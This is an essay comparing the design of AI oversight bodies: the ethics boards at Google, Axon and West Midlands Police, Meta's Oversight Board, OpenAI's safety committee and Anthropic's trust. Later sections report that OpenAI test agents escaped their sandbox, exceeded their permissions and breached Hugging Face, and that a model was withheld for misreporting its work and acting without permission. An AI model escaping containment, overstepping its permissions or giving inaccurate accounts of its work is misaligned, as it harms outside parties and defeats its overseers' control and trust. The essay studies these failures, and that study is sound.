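*How to design an AI ethics board* (Schuett, Reuel and Carlier, 2023) describes five choices a company faces when it creates such a board: what the board is responsible for, what legal form it takes, who sits on it, how it makes decisions and whether they bind the company, and what resources it gets. The paper draws partly on the failures of boards at Google and Axon, so those two cases can't independently confirm its advice. A police committee in England and the later history of Meta's Oversight Board are better tests.

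### Google's council

In March 2019 Google announced an eight-member Advanced Technology External Advisory Council, which was to meet four times a year and publish a report on its discussions. Many employees objected to two members, the president of a conservative think tank and the head of a drone company, and petitioned Google to drop the think tank president. Another member, the privacy researcher Alessandro Acquisti, announced his resignation on Twitter. Google dissolved the council little more than a week after announcing it.

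The council never met, so it gave Google no advice. Schuett and colleagues conclude that a board's survival can depend on its first appointments, and suggest having a formation committee with enough time and expertise choose the members. Such a committee might have discovered the objections before the announcement, but it might also have chosen the same people if Google wanted a range of political views.

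### Axon's board and the Taser drone

Axon makes Tasers and body cameras for the police. Its AI ethics board, created in 2018, consisted of academics, lawyers, activists and former police officers. Members met officially twice a year, with contact in between. Axon paid each of them $5,000 a year plus $5,000 per meeting.

Axon followed some of its AI ethics board's most important early advice. The Policing Project's *First Report of the Axon AI Ethics Board* explains that the board thought face recognition was too unreliable for body cameras, especially because it performed unequally across races and genders. The board asked Axon not to develop face-matching products, and Axon agreed. Axon also withdrew a tool for collecting data from social media.

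The board then spent more than a year considering a drone that could fire a Taser. Axon proposed a small pilot in which police would use the drone only where it might save an officer from having to shoot someone. In spring 2022 the board voted 8–4 against even this pilot. The board knew Axon might go ahead anyway, so it also described the controls a responsible pilot would need.

On 2 June 2022, nine days after a gunman killed 21 people at a school in Uvalde, Texas, Axon announced that it had formally begun developing Taser drones to stop mass shootings, and proposed stationing them in schools and other public places. Axon's ethics board had never considered this use. Its chair, Barry Friedman, told The Markup that he had begged Axon's chief executive, Rick Smith, to consult the board before going public, as its operating principles required (*Axon's Ethics Board Resigned Over Taser-Armed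 Drones*, 2023).

Nine members of Axon's AI ethics board resigned on 6 June 2022. (Published accounts put the board's size at 11, 12 or 13, but the vote implies at least 12.) In the Policing Project's *Statement of Resigning Axon AI Ethics Board Members* (2022), the nine wrote that they had always known they could only advise, and had seen Axon reject their advice before. This time Axon had also broken its commitment to consult them.

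### What the resignations achieved

Axon paused the drone the same day, according to MPR News' *Axon halts plans for Taser drone as 9 on ethics board resign* (2022). Schuett and colleagues list resignation among the ways to put pressure on a company without legal force, along with publicity, staff protests and shareholder activism. The Axon case suggests resignation can work very quickly, though people outside the board had also criticised the drone announcement. Axon probably also gave up little by pausing. Government Fleet's *Axon Pauses Development of Active Shooter Response Drone* (2022) reports that Smith called the school drone an idea, not a product.

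Axon did not give up the idea of a Taser drone. In April 2023 it said it saw opportunities to explore robots with "less-lethal" weapons, and in July it bought Sky-Hero, a Belgian maker of drones and ground vehicles. A charitable foundation that held Axon shares proposed that the company stop developing the Taser drone. Axon replied that such a drone could probably have replaced lethal force in 57% of fatal police shootings, but did not share its analysis when The Markup asked about it. In its 2022–23 annual report, Axon said it had not shipped any Taser drones.

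The former members published a report on the drone in January 2023. They wanted a human to make every decision to use force, and local lawmakers to approve the drones first. But they could no longer see what Axon was planning, which they had considered one of the main benefits of serving on the board. Axon seems to have removed the old board's reports from its website.

Axon replaced the board with an Ethics and Equity Advisory Council, which it describes as independent. In 2023 The Markup found that an Axon executive led the council and that Axon's website had neither the council's reports nor its operating principles. Axon has since published a year-end report for 2023. According to Axon's *Our commitment to responsible innovation*, the council reviews a limited number of early-stage products each year.

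Axon followed the board's advice on face recognition for about six years. In December 2025, police in Edmonton, Canada, began testing Axon body cameras that can recognise faces (Edmonton Police Service, *Police begin Proof of Concept testing of Facial Recognition*, 2025). In *Exploring the future of responsible facial recognition on body-worn cameras* (2025), Smith, Axon's chief executive, explains that the company stopped in 2019 because the technology was not ready for responsible use. This is consistent with the board's objection that face recognition was not yet reliable enough. But the board no longer existed to judge whether the technology had improved enough. Friedman told the Associated Press, in a story carried by the Daily Herald, that Axon was moving ahead without enough public debate, testing or expert vetting.

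A board at one company also can't stop its competitors. CBS News' *Schools are testing pepper-spraying, strobe-flashing drones to stop shooters* reports that schools in three American states were to get another company's drones in the 2026–27 school year. A Florida high school already has them. Remote pilots can use the drones' sirens, strobe lights and pepper gel against an attacker (Roebuck (2026), in *Could drones stop a school shooter?*). Axon is expanding its own business in drones that police send to view an incident before officers arrive. In November 2026 it agreed to a $1.2 billion deal to become the exclusive distributor of Skydio's drones to police in the United States and Canada (Roebuck (2026), in *Axon to become exclusive distributor of Skydio drones to police*).

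Resignation is a limited sanction because a member can use it only once. Suppose a board persuades the company to improve one product in three and expects to review six more. If its members resign, they give up about two future improvements for a better chance of stopping the present product. Resigning may still be the right choice, because members who stay lend their reputations to whatever the company does next. The Axon board had few milder options left. It had voted against the pilot and pleaded with the company, and was only starting to write its public report when Axon made the announcement.

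### A police committee that stayed

West Midlands Police, the force for Birmingham and the surrounding area, has a Data Analytics Lab that builds tools such as models that predict reoffending. A data ethics committee advises the chief constable and the elected police and crime commissioner on whether each of the Lab's projects should go ahead or change, under the commissioner's *Ethics Committee Terms of Reference* (2019). The committee can recommend approval, approval with minor or major amendments, or rejection. It can also ask for more information or advise on a tool already in use. Its members are volunteers, and it has no budget or powers of its own.

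Oswald, Paterson-Young and colleagues (2024), in *Ethical review to support Responsible Artificial Intelligence (AI) in policing*, read the committee's papers and interviewed 26 people, including ten of its members and six police and Lab staff. By July 2024 the committee had met 20 times and considered several projects at each meeting, some of them more than once. It publishes most of its papers and minutes, but no public document consistently records whether the police followed its advice, so outsiders cannot calculate a compliance rate. Two of the researchers sit on the committee, and Oswald chairs it, so the favourable findings need some caution. Much of the criticism also comes from members, who had less reason to exaggerate it.

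The police changed or dropped projects after hearing from the committee. One model was meant to predict who would commit an offence with a gun or knife within two years. Its developers put its success rate at 54%, and the committee repeatedly told them this wasn't good enough. The developers then found an error in the code, which the committee had not known about, and the true rate was much lower. They shelved the project, partly because of the committee's objections.

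Another model predicts which offenders will commit seriously harmful crimes. After the committee raised concerns about bias, the Lab removed records of searches in which officers had found nothing. One member also recalled advising the Lab to use data only on people who had been charged. In a 2022 evaluation, however, the Lab recommended adding data on people the police had suspected but not charged, and the committee and the Lab were still discussing this in June 2024. A committee may therefore have to defend its advice again a few years after the police have accepted it.

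The committee also seems to have missed a problem with this model. An evaluation covering September 2021 to April 2022 put the model's accuracy at 92%, but the evaluation's other figures imply that only about 54 of every 1,000 offenders belonged in the high-harm group. The model would have flagged about 41 of these, missed 13, and wrongly flagged about 66 other people. Only 38% of those it flagged (41 of 107) belonged in the group, a lower share than in the first tests. The Lab presented the evaluation to the committee in November 2022, and the minutes of that and later meetings record no comment on the fall in that share. Oswald and colleagues suggest that members may have found it hard to judge what such changes meant. Early results from a rebuilt version were much better.

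Members knew even less about tools once the police were using them, because no rule required the Lab to bring those tools back for review. One member thought there was a tiny chance that some projects were going ahead without anyone telling the committee, but "wouldn't want to put my house on it".

Yet the committee influenced some projects before it saw them. Lab staff were not prepared to defend one proposal to the committee as it stood, so they told colleagues to rethink how they presented it. A police interviewee complained that finished tools sat unused while staff waited for the committee's permission, which they did not need. In Aghion and Tirole's terms, the committee had gained some real authority without any formal authority. It could easily lose that authority, which depended on staff who often moved to other jobs. Some police staff thought the committee went too far when it asked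 whether the police should be using drones at all, because the chief constable had already decided that they should.

The committee is now called the West Midlands Police Data, Technology and Operational Ethics Panel, and its annual report for 2024/25 describes several more changes. The police wanted an AI chatbot to answer calls to 101, the non-emergency number. Panel members worried that callers might mistake the chatbot for a person, and that it might not understand some of them. The police then made it tell callers that it was a chatbot and let them skip it to speak to a person.

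These examples come from the panel's own account of its success. Oswald and colleagues had recommended an annual report and a record of how each piece of advice affected the project. The annual report gives examples of advice the police took but does not list every recommendation with its outcome.

### One board with two kinds of decision

Meta's Oversight Board reviews the company's decisions to remove or leave up posts on Facebook and Instagram. Software makes many of the initial decisions. Meta funds a trust, which funds a separate company that contracts with the board's members. In 2023, Schuett and colleagues reported that the board had 22 members and an annual budget of $20 million, and that they knew of no other AI ethics board that could make binding decisions.

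If the Oversight Board rules that a post should go back up or come down, Meta has seven days to comply, unless doing so would break the law. The board can also recommend changes to Meta's general policies. Meta has to reply to these recommendations within 60 days, but it can refuse them.

In December 2025 the board reported that Meta had consistently followed its rulings and had implemented 75% of its more than 300 recommendations. The board does the counting itself but relies on evidence from Meta, which also publishes its own progress reports.

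We can't conclude from these figures that making a decision binding raises compliance from 75% to nearly 100%. A ruling usually concerns one post, takes Meta almost no effort to carry out, and is easy for anyone to check. A recommendation might ask Meta to reword a rule, or to change how it moderates posts in dozens of languages. Meta can carry out part of it or take years over it, so someone has to decide what counts as implementation. The board can also choose recommendations that Meta is likely to accept, just as the English ombudsman sometimes chooses ones that the bodies it oversees are likely to accept.

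The rates also don't measure the board's influence over Meta's largest decisions. On 7 January 2025 Meta announced that it would end its fact-checking programme in the United States, replace it with notes written by users, and relax its rules on hateful speech. In April the board criticised Meta for announcing the changes hastily, outside its regular procedure, and without saying publicly whether it had first assessed their effect on human rights.

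The board issued this criticism alongside a group of rulings. It overturned Meta's decisions to leave up three posts about the summer 2024 riots in Britain, so Meta had to remove them. But the board could only recommend that Meta assess the new policies' effects on human rights. Later in 2025 Meta asked the board which countries to leave out when it extended users' notes beyond the United States, so the board was advising on how to carry out a policy Meta had already chosen.

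A cumulative implementation rate can also hide a reversal. If Meta clarified a rule in 2022, as recommended, and then abolished the rule in 2025, the recommendation would still count as implemented unless someone changed the record.

### Testing the design advice

The four bodies made different choices, and some of these seem to have mattered more than others.

| | Google's council | Axon's board | West Midlands committee | Meta's Oversight Board |
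|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who chose the first members | Google | Axon | The commissioner's office appointed the chair | A formation committee |
| Time | Four meetings a year planned | Two official meetings a year | At least four meetings a year | Paid part-time work |
| Force of its decisions | Advisory | Advisory | Advisory | Binding on posts, advisory on policy |
| Main weakness | Staff rejected some of the members | Axon could bypass it | It rarely learned how tools worked in use | Meta can change policy without it |

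Schuett and colleagues expect boards with binding powers to be more effective, but expect most companies to refuse to create them. Meta's board fits both predictions, because Meta gave it binding power over individual posts but kept control of policy. Contracts are also limited, because the worst legal consequence for a company that breaks one is having to pay for the breach.

The paper also warns that a board can't respond to an emergency if it is unable to meet at short notice. At Axon, the members learned of the announcement in time to plead with the company, so this was not the main problem. Secure funding is not enough either. Meta funds the trust several years in advance, which makes it harder to punish the board by cutting its budget, but the board still had no say over the changes of January 2025.

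The West Midlands committee had the fewest resources of the three that gave advice, yet it influenced many projects. The Lab routinely brought its projects to the committee, often while they were still easy to change, which may have helped. It probably also helped that the committee answered to an elected commissioner who was independent of the police force. A company's ethics board can usually appeal only to the company itself. Ryan Calo, one of the nine who left Axon's board, told The Markup that ethics needs the law as a "backstop".

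## Have AI company boards with the power to stop a release used it?

Axon's ethics board could vote against a product but couldn't stop it. At OpenAI, a committee of directors can halt an AI model's release, and its chair has testified that the committee formally asked for a delay twice. OpenAI has also publicly held back models and training runs several times since August 2026, but its managers and researchers seem to have made those decisions.

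### What companies have put in writing

Few AI companies say clearly who has the power to stop a release, so it is hard to count those that give it to an overseer. After a summit in Seoul in 2024, twelve companies published *frontier safety frameworks*, which are policies for managing catastrophic risks from their most advanced models. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) compares these policies with risk management in older industries such as aviation and nuclear power.

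They scored each framework on 65 criteria, 780 scores in all, and supported every score with quotations and reasons. Some criteria carry more weight than others, so a company that scored 75% on one criterion and 0% on another with half the weight would average 50% for the two. Anthropic had the highest overall score, 34%, and Cohere the lowest, 8%. The median was 18%. A company that matched its best peer on every criterion would score 54%, so an impossible standard doesn't fully explain the low scores.

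These scores measure what companies have promised, and a company may behave better or worse than its promises. The wording still matters to any overseer who wants to rely on it. Most of the companies wrote that they "may consider" serious steps such as pausing development, or would take them "as appropriate", and left it unclear who makes the final decision or can veto it. Several judge their risks partly by comparison with competitors, so a lapse at one company could lower the standard at the others.

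Across the twelve companies, the median score for having a senior executive in charge of risk was 0%. Only Anthropic described such a post in detail, for which it scored 75%. Seven companies scored 0% for internal audit. An overseer with a clear right to stop a release therefore seems unusual, at least on paper.

### The joint board with Microsoft

Before OpenAI had a safety committee, it set up a Deployment Safety Board with Microsoft, its largest investor. Neither company could release a sufficiently powerful model without the board's approval. The board's members came from the two companies, so they were checking their own colleagues' work.

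Keach Hagey's *The Optimist* (2025), a biography of OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, describes how the companies sometimes bypassed this board. In late 2022 Microsoft tested an early version of the model GPT-4 on users in India without the joint board's approval, which Microsoft confirmed to the New York Times in 2024. Nobody told OpenAI's own directors. One found out from an employee in a corridor after a six-hour board meeting.

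Around the same time, Altman told the directors that the joint board had approved three additions to GPT-4. Helen Toner, one of the directors, asked for proof and found the joint board had approved only one.

The test in India was small, but it exposed a weakness that the joint board shared with Axon's ethics board. The joint board could refuse only what the companies brought to it, so either company could avoid a refusal by not asking for approval.

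### Five days in November 2023

OpenAI's directors had much more power than the joint board. They ran the nonprofit that controlled the company, and they could overrule or dismiss its managers. On 17 November 2023, four of the six directors dismissed Altman, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with them but giving almost no details.

Microsoft offered jobs to Altman and to any staff who followed him. More than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees signed a letter threatening to leave unless the directors resigned. Many of these employees were about to sell shares in a deal that valued the company at about $86 billion, and that deal was in doubt without Altman. By the following Wednesday he had an agreement to return. Three of the four directors who had voted against him, including Toner, lost their seats.

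The directors were not trying to stop a release. WilmerHale, a law firm that reviewed the episode for the new board, concluded in March 2024 that they had not acted out of concern about the safety of OpenAI's products. Toner later said that Altman had given the board inaccurate information about the company's safety procedures on several occasions. If so, the directors would have had trouble judging whether a release should be stopped.

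In Aghion and Tirole's terms, the directors had complete formal authority, but the staff and Microsoft had real authority because they could take most of the company's value elsewhere. Dismissing a chief executive is also a clumsy way to deal with one unsafe model, like the drastic penalties at the top of Ayres and Braithwaite's pyramid. After 2023, OpenAI's directors had even less reason to think a dismissal would work.

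### The Safety and Security Committee

OpenAI's new board created a Safety and Security Committee in May 2024. At first the committee, which included Altman, could only make recommendations to the full board (Carrier Management, 2024). Altman left it later that year, when Zico Kolter, a machine learning professor at Carnegie Mellon University, became its chair. According to OpenAI (2025), by February 2025 the committee could delay a release until the company had resolved safety concerns.

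In October 2025 OpenAI turned its business into a public benefit corporation, a company that has to pursue a stated mission as well as profit. The nonprofit still controls it. The attorneys general of California and Delaware obtained commitments from OpenAI in return for not opposing the change. Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) sets out what they mean for the committee:

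- It remains part of the nonprofit, and oversees how the company develops and releases models.
- It can require the company to reduce a risk or halt a release, even if OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow the release.
- Its chair can't be a director of the company, but can attend all the company's board meetings and receives the same information as its directors.

OpenAI's rules would let managers release a model that scored just below the level requiring extra protection against misuse by terrorists, but the committee could still stop the release.

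In an interview for *The professor leading OpenAI's safety panel* (O'Brien, 2025), Kolter said the agreements largely confirmed the authority his committee already had. But they also made it harder for OpenAI to take that authority away.

Managers still make the ordinary decisions. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, its policy on severe risks, an internal Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards, and the company's leadership accepts or rejects them. The committee oversees these decisions.

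The agreements also promised the committee a contractual right of approval over the company's safety and security decisions. OpenAI has not published the contract, so outsiders don't know whether the committee's veto means a release must wait for its consent or can go ahead unless it objects. The difference matters if members are too busy to respond, because the release could then go ahead only under the second arrangement.

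### Two requests for delay

In November 2025 Kolter would not tell O'Brien whether the committee had ever halted a release, because its proceedings were confidential. In May 2026 he testified in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI that the committee had twice "sort of formally requested a delay", as quoted by Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign by critics of OpenAI's restructuring. He said the committee had also delayed models many other times by asking for information or more data before its final review, and that the company had not resisted.

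This is the best public evidence that a safety committee at an AI company has used its power over a release. Not For Private Gain, which criticises OpenAI on many other points, accepts it as proof that OpenAI is honouring that part of the agreements. But nobody outside OpenAI knows which models the committee delayed, for how long, what was wrong with them, or whether the company fixed the problem before release. The two requests may have come before the agreements, since the committee could already delay a release.

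The lack of resistance could mean that OpenAI's managers take the committee seriously, perhaps because they know it could issue an order. It could also mean that the committee asked only for short delays that had little effect on the company. Whether two requests is many or few depends on how many models the committee reviewed, and that number isn't public either.

### The decisions before the Hugging Face breach

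The committee faced its most serious challenge a few weeks after Kolter testified. In July 2026, OpenAI models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and data, during tests of how well they could find and exploit software weaknesses. OpenAI had switched off some safeguards for the tests and relied on an isolated computing environment to contain the models.

OpenAI staff had several earlier chances to stop. In late May, an internal team saw AI agents getting onto the internet and exchanging messages without permission. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) acknowledges that the leaders who dealt with a related security incident in July did not see the significance of this.

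On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alarm, and responders traced the suspicious activity to one of the tests. The on-call staff advised that the test did not need to be stopped, according to OpenAI's technical report on the incident. On 5 July a second alarm led responders to discover that agents had taken over an internal service that supplied the agents with software. Staff took the service offline and closed the weaknesses they knew about, and testing resumed on 7 July. The agents found another way out the next day and broke into Hugging Face between 11 and 13 July.

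Hugging Face detected the attack and published a warning on 16 July without knowing who was responsible, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. OpenAI did not yet know who was responsible either. After a third alarm on 19 July, its staff began stopping the tests, and the next day they asked Hugging Face to cancel some stolen credentials. Hugging Face replied that it had already cancelled them, and OpenAI realised that its own models had carried out the attack (Willison, 2026, *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*). OpenAI said so publicly on 21 July.

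On-call responders let the tests continue in June. OpenAI hasn't said who approved the restart on 7 July. It has acknowledged that, with hindsight, some early signals could have led to a faster response.

The caveat about hindsight is fair, because the responders in June were looking at hacking activity in a test designed to produce hacking, and we don't know how many similar alarms had turned out to be harmless. But familiarity may have been part of the problem, as it was when NASA's engineers became used to damaged seals. Not For Private Gain quotes an OpenAI employee who admitted that "related incidents have been happening for a while". The restart in July is harder to excuse, because by then staff knew that agents had gained an administrator's control over part of OpenAI's own network.

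### What reached the committee?

It isn't publicly known whether anyone told the Safety and Security Committee about these events before 21 July. Three days later, an OpenAI spokesperson told Fortune (2026) that the company was reviewing the incident with the committee's oversight. The committee may have had no role in the decisions under review.

OpenAI's rules may not have required anyone to inform the committee. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026 to comply with Californian and European law, outlines how staff should assess, investigate and escalate safety incidents. It mentions the committee only as a body that will see important changes to the framework. The detailed procedures are in a separate plan, which may include more about the committee's role. By contrast, an American auditor who learns of a possible illegal act must by law make sure that the client's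 audit committee knows.

The power to halt a release was also poorly suited to this danger, because the model that did most of the damage was a research prototype that OpenAI never intended to release. The committee's remit also covers model development, so it could probably have insisted on safer testing, but only if it had known that the tests were going wrong. A committee that sees a model only shortly before its release will miss any harm the model does during training and testing.

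### Part-time members and overlapping boards

Not For Private Gain argues that the committee isn't equipped to find out such things for itself. Its members are part-time directors, and there is no public evidence that the nonprofit has staff to help them oversee the company, although it has hired people to give out grants. Nathan Calvin, one of the report's five signatories, had told O'Brien ten months earlier that he was "cautiously optimistic" about the committee, particularly if it could hire staff.

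The critics' other main complaint is that the nonprofit and the company have almost the same directors. Until September 2026, Kolter was the only director who sat on the nonprofit's board but not the company's. The others were supposed to supervise the company for the nonprofit while also helping to run it. David Vélez and Robin Vince, who joined both boards in July, each run a business that is a prominent OpenAI customer.

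Bret Taylor chairs both boards. When a lawyer in the Musk case asked him whether the nonprofit had staff working on AI safety research, he replied that the company was the part of OpenAI that "ensures safety", and called the nonprofit a "grantmaking organization". Although the question was only about research, his answer is in some tension with agreements that are supposed to give the nonprofit the final say on safety.

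OpenAI seems not to have answered these points one by one. It told Fortune that the committee is overseeing the investigation, but didn't say what resources the committee has. The lack of public evidence doesn't prove that the committee has no help. The agreements entitle the nonprofit to call on the company's employees. That would give the committee expert help, but from people whose managers it is supposed to check.

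The critics also have a stake in the argument, since they opposed the restructuring. But they mostly want to know when the committee learned of each incident, what it did in response, and how much money and staff it has. OpenAI could settle several of their doubts by publishing this information.

### Four decisions to hold back

After the breach, OpenAI announced four decisions to hold something back in less than eight weeks.

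| Date in 2026 | What OpenAI held back | The reason it gave |
|---|---|---|
| 7 August | Some work on its next model, Astra | It could not rule out that Astra had critical hacking abilities |
| 18 August | Some training of its most advanced models | The Hugging Face breach, and the evidence about Astra |
| Late September | Training and testing of its most capable models | An AI agent had got round the limits on its internet access and queried a public chatbot |
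| 28 September | The release of GPT-6.1 Astra | The model did not meet its standards for honesty and for staying within its permissions |

According to Mint's *OpenAI pauses some work on new AI model over cybersecurity concerns*, the 7 August pause was one of the first times an AI developer had publicly held back a model's development over security. It was also the closest OpenAI came to following an automatic trigger. Under the Preparedness Framework, once a model reaches the "Critical" level of a dangerous ability, OpenAI must have safeguards in place during development, even if it doesn't plan to release the model.

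The trigger did not fully set out the required safeguards. OpenAI had promised to update the framework before any model reached the critical level, partly because it had not yet worked out which safeguards would be enough. Not For Private Gain points out that OpenAI then classed Astra as critical without updating the framework, so it had to decide on the safeguards as it went along. Prompt corrective action, the American trigger for banks, at least sets out the response in advance.

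OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* explains the wider slowdown of 18 August. Heath (2026) reported in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* that the company moved resources into safety at the same time. Ten days later, OpenAI restarted its largest training run, and in September it released GPT-6 Astra. The September pause in training lasted until 1 October.

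OpenAI presented all of these as the company's own decisions. The fullest account of who was involved covers GPT-6.1 Astra, the planned successor to GPT-6 Astra. Researchers had raised concerns during internal testing, according to Beaumont's Associated Press story, *OpenAI delays new AI model over security concerns*. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, then explained the decision to the press. She described a trade-off between making a model persistent enough to finish difficult tasks and keeping it from exceeding what the user has authorised, according to CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*. Neither story mentions the Safety and Security Committee.

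*Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, by the commentator thezvi, quotes a Wall Street Journal report that the model was less honest with users than its predecessor about what it had and hadn't done, and more prone to going ahead without permission, sometimes using outside tools when this might be unsafe. Altman described the decision to pull the model as part of the normal course of business, since it would not have been good for users.

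Altman's description suggests why this decision was fairly easy. Customers don't want a model that misleads them about its work, and OpenAI was already selling another model that was less than a month old. OpenAI did have something to lose, because Anthropic had a strong competing model. Although the decision was voluntary, outside pressure may have contributed to it. The announcement came the day before AI executives were due to meet President Trump, when the industry was under pressure to show that it could control its products.

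Toner, who now runs a research centre at Georgetown University, called the delay a good decision in an interview carried by WBOI's *OpenAI stops training latests models, citing safety concerns* (2026). But she thought all the leading companies were racing each other, and questioned whether the public could trust them to weigh the risks the way it would want with a competitor "breathing down their neck".

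The four decisions are good evidence that OpenAI's managers will stop a model when they themselves think it is faulty or hard to control. The decisions don't show what would happen if the managers wanted to release a model and the committee didn't. Kolter's two requests are the only known cases that might have involved such a conflict, and they didn't if the managers agreed with him straight away. The committee could also have influenced the later decisions in private by asking for data, as it had done before.

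### Who signs the safety case

OpenAI has since introduced more formal checks. *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, which the company published on the day it withheld GPT-6.1 Astra, proposes requiring researchers to document a training run's safety before continuing it. Ideally they would write a *safety case*, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the risks are acceptable. Nuclear operators and aircraft makers already use safety cases. OpenAI calls this an "aspirational north star" and admits that it can't yet make its safety cases as rigorous as theirs.

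At Silicon Valley Bank, the burden of proof fell on the supervisors. Under OpenAI's proposal, a safety case would instead require the researchers who want to continue to show that it is safe. Much then depends on who judges their argument. According to thezvi, OpenAI's guidelines give that job to the research lead, the head of safety and the chief scientist, all of whom work for the company. He would add the board and ordinary technical staff so that one level of management doesn't make every decision.

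A reasonable argument against involving the board each time is that part-time directors who had to approve every training run would either slow the work down or, more probably, sign whatever the experts gave them. They might do better to choose a few safety cases and have an independent reviewer examine them closely.

The rules became firmer in November. Under OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), a model must pass a safety review before employees can use it for practical work, and again before the public can use it. But OpenAI writes only that its decisions "may be reviewed" with the Safety Advisory Group and overseen by the committee, so it remains unclear how often the committee will see the result.

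### A new member and three dismissals

The committee gained an expert on 9 September 2026, when Paul Christiano joined it and the nonprofit's board. He had helped develop the standard method of training AI models from human feedback while at OpenAI, and later advised the US government on AI standards. He is only a non-voting observer on the company's board, according to *Paul Christiano entra nel consiglio OpenAI* (2026). He therefore appears to meet the agreements' requirement that OpenAI have, by late October, a second director who serves only the nonprofit.

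Christiano is unlikely to understate the danger from AI. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* (Christiano, 2026), he puts the risk of a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control over AI at 4% within a year and 15% within three years, though he stresses these are rough personal estimates. He doesn't think the industry, including OpenAI, is on course to reduce the risk to an acceptable level. He also writes that his appointment doesn't mean he endorses OpenAI's safety practices, and that people should judge the company by behaviour and results they can verify.

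An expert can ask better questions, but still depends on employees to tell him what is going wrong. Three weeks after he joined, OpenAI dismissed three members of its safety team. Two of them, Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni, had worked on the investigation of the Hugging Face breach. Korbak was the technical contact for METR, an outside research group that OpenAI had asked to examine it. The third, Jasmine Wang, was a programme manager.

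The two sides disagree about why the three were dismissed, according to *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026). OpenAI said they had mishandled sensitive information and that it had found a pattern of misconduct. It did not link the dismissals to METR or to the breach. Korbak said managers told him, though not in writing, that he was dismissed for how he had communicated with METR. He described this communication as his job. Wang said OpenAI accused her of reading an executive's email. She said the company had given her access for recruitment work and had not removed it when she asked. All three denied leaking concerns about Astra to the press.

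Outsiders can't tell who is right, because OpenAI has not published its evidence. A company is entitled to dismiss people who misuse confidential information, but even justified dismissals can discourage their colleagues from speaking. The three wrote that current employees were now afraid to speak. The three have an interest in saying this, and a confidential survey of the safety staff would be better evidence. If it is true, raising a concern has become riskier for employees, and fewer concerns will reach the committee, whatever powers it has.

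### Anthropic's trust

Members of Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust own no shares in the company. The trust can elect a majority of Anthropic's directors, but it has no vote on individual releases. If its members believed that Anthropic was about to release a dangerous model, they would have to persuade the directors to overrule the managers, or replace directors who refused. The model could be released before they succeeded. OpenAI's committee can act directly, but most of its members have so far also helped to run the company.

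Anthropic's executives mainly decide whether to release a particular model. The company's Responsible Scaling Policy describes the safeguards that models need as they become more capable. Under the version in force when Stelling and colleagues scored it, the chief executive and a "responsible scaling officer" decided whether the safeguards were good enough. They had to inform the board and the trust before going ahead, but they didn't need anyone's consent.

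Early versions of the policy also committed Anthropic to pause if a model's abilities exceeded what its safeguards could handle. The third version, which took effect in February 2026, no longer includes an unconditional promise to pause. Anthropic argued that if one developer stops while others continue, the least careful ones may take the lead. The company now relies more on publishing regular risk reports. Its score of 34% predates this change, which left the board and the trust with a weaker promise to hold the managers to.

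Anthropic has nonetheless slowed down since then. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that it had delayed training its next large model by at least six weeks, until January, to improve security and alignment. It had also paused the general release of new frontier models until it had better filters against misuse. Amodei said no incident had prompted the training delay, which makes it a stronger sign of caution than a pause after an embarrassing breach. But a few weeks is a modest sacrifice for a company that expects to stay among the leaders.

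The delay appears to have been management's decision, as OpenAI's delays were. I found no public record of Anthropic's board or its trust forcing the company to withhold a model. If management later ends a pause too early, the trust's main remedy is still to change the board. That remedy is not completely secure, because a large enough majority of shareholders can alter the trust's powers without the trustees' agreement.

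## Who outside an AI company can force it to correct a known danger?

If neither the managers nor the board of an AI company stops a dangerous project, someone outside the company has to. The United States has no regulator that licenses advanced AI models, so officials there have mostly relied on charity, consumer protection and export laws. The European Union has given its AI Office powers designed for this purpose, but they took effect only in August 2026.

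| Authority | What it can do | How fast | Use so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| State attorneys general | Oppose a restructuring, or ask a court for an order | Months to bargain, possibly years in court | 20 commitments from OpenAI in 2025, and a lawsuit in November 2026 |
| California, under its AI safety law | Seek a fine if a company breaks its own safety policy | As long as a court case takes | A watchdog has complained, but the state won't confirm an investigation |
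| EU AI Office | Demand information, test a model, restrict or recall it | In steps, with no overall deadline | Too new to judge |
| US Commerce Department | Restrict a model as an export | At once | Anthropic withdrew two models for 19 days |
| Evaluators working inside a company | Report what they find | Weeks or months | Four agreements with OpenAI in November 2026 |

### OpenAI's need for consent

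A state's attorney general is its chief legal officer and protects the assets of charities. OpenAI began as a nonprofit, so to restructure its business it had to satisfy the attorneys general of California, where it is based, and Delaware, where it is incorporated. Either could have tried to block the plan.

Both officials also used this position to raise concerns about OpenAI's products. In early September 2025, Rob Bonta of California and Kathleen Jennings of Delaware wrote to OpenAI about recent deaths, including that of a 16-year-old whose parents blamed ChatGPT for his suicide. Bonta let OpenAI decide how to make ChatGPT safer but expected a response within days or weeks, according to The San Francisco Standard's *California puts OpenAI on notice about ‘serious concerns’ with ChatGPT’s safety* (2025). OpenAI had announced parental controls two days before the letter, but the parents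 were also suing the company, so it is hard to tell how much the attorneys general's review influenced the announcement.

In October, nearly a year after OpenAI first proposed the restructuring, Bonta and Jennings agreed not to object in return for 20 commitments. One preserved the safety committee's power to halt a release. Others let the attorneys general monitor OpenAI afterwards, as Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI’s Restructuring* (2025) explains. Senior executives must be available to meet the attorneys general's staff at least every quarter, and OpenAI must give 21 days' notice of any deal that would reduce the nonprofit's rights. The attorneys general can hire experts to examine such a deal at OpenAI's expense. In principle, they could also intervene if the safety committee let a dangerous model through for commercial reasons, because the nonprofit's directors have a legal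 duty to its mission.

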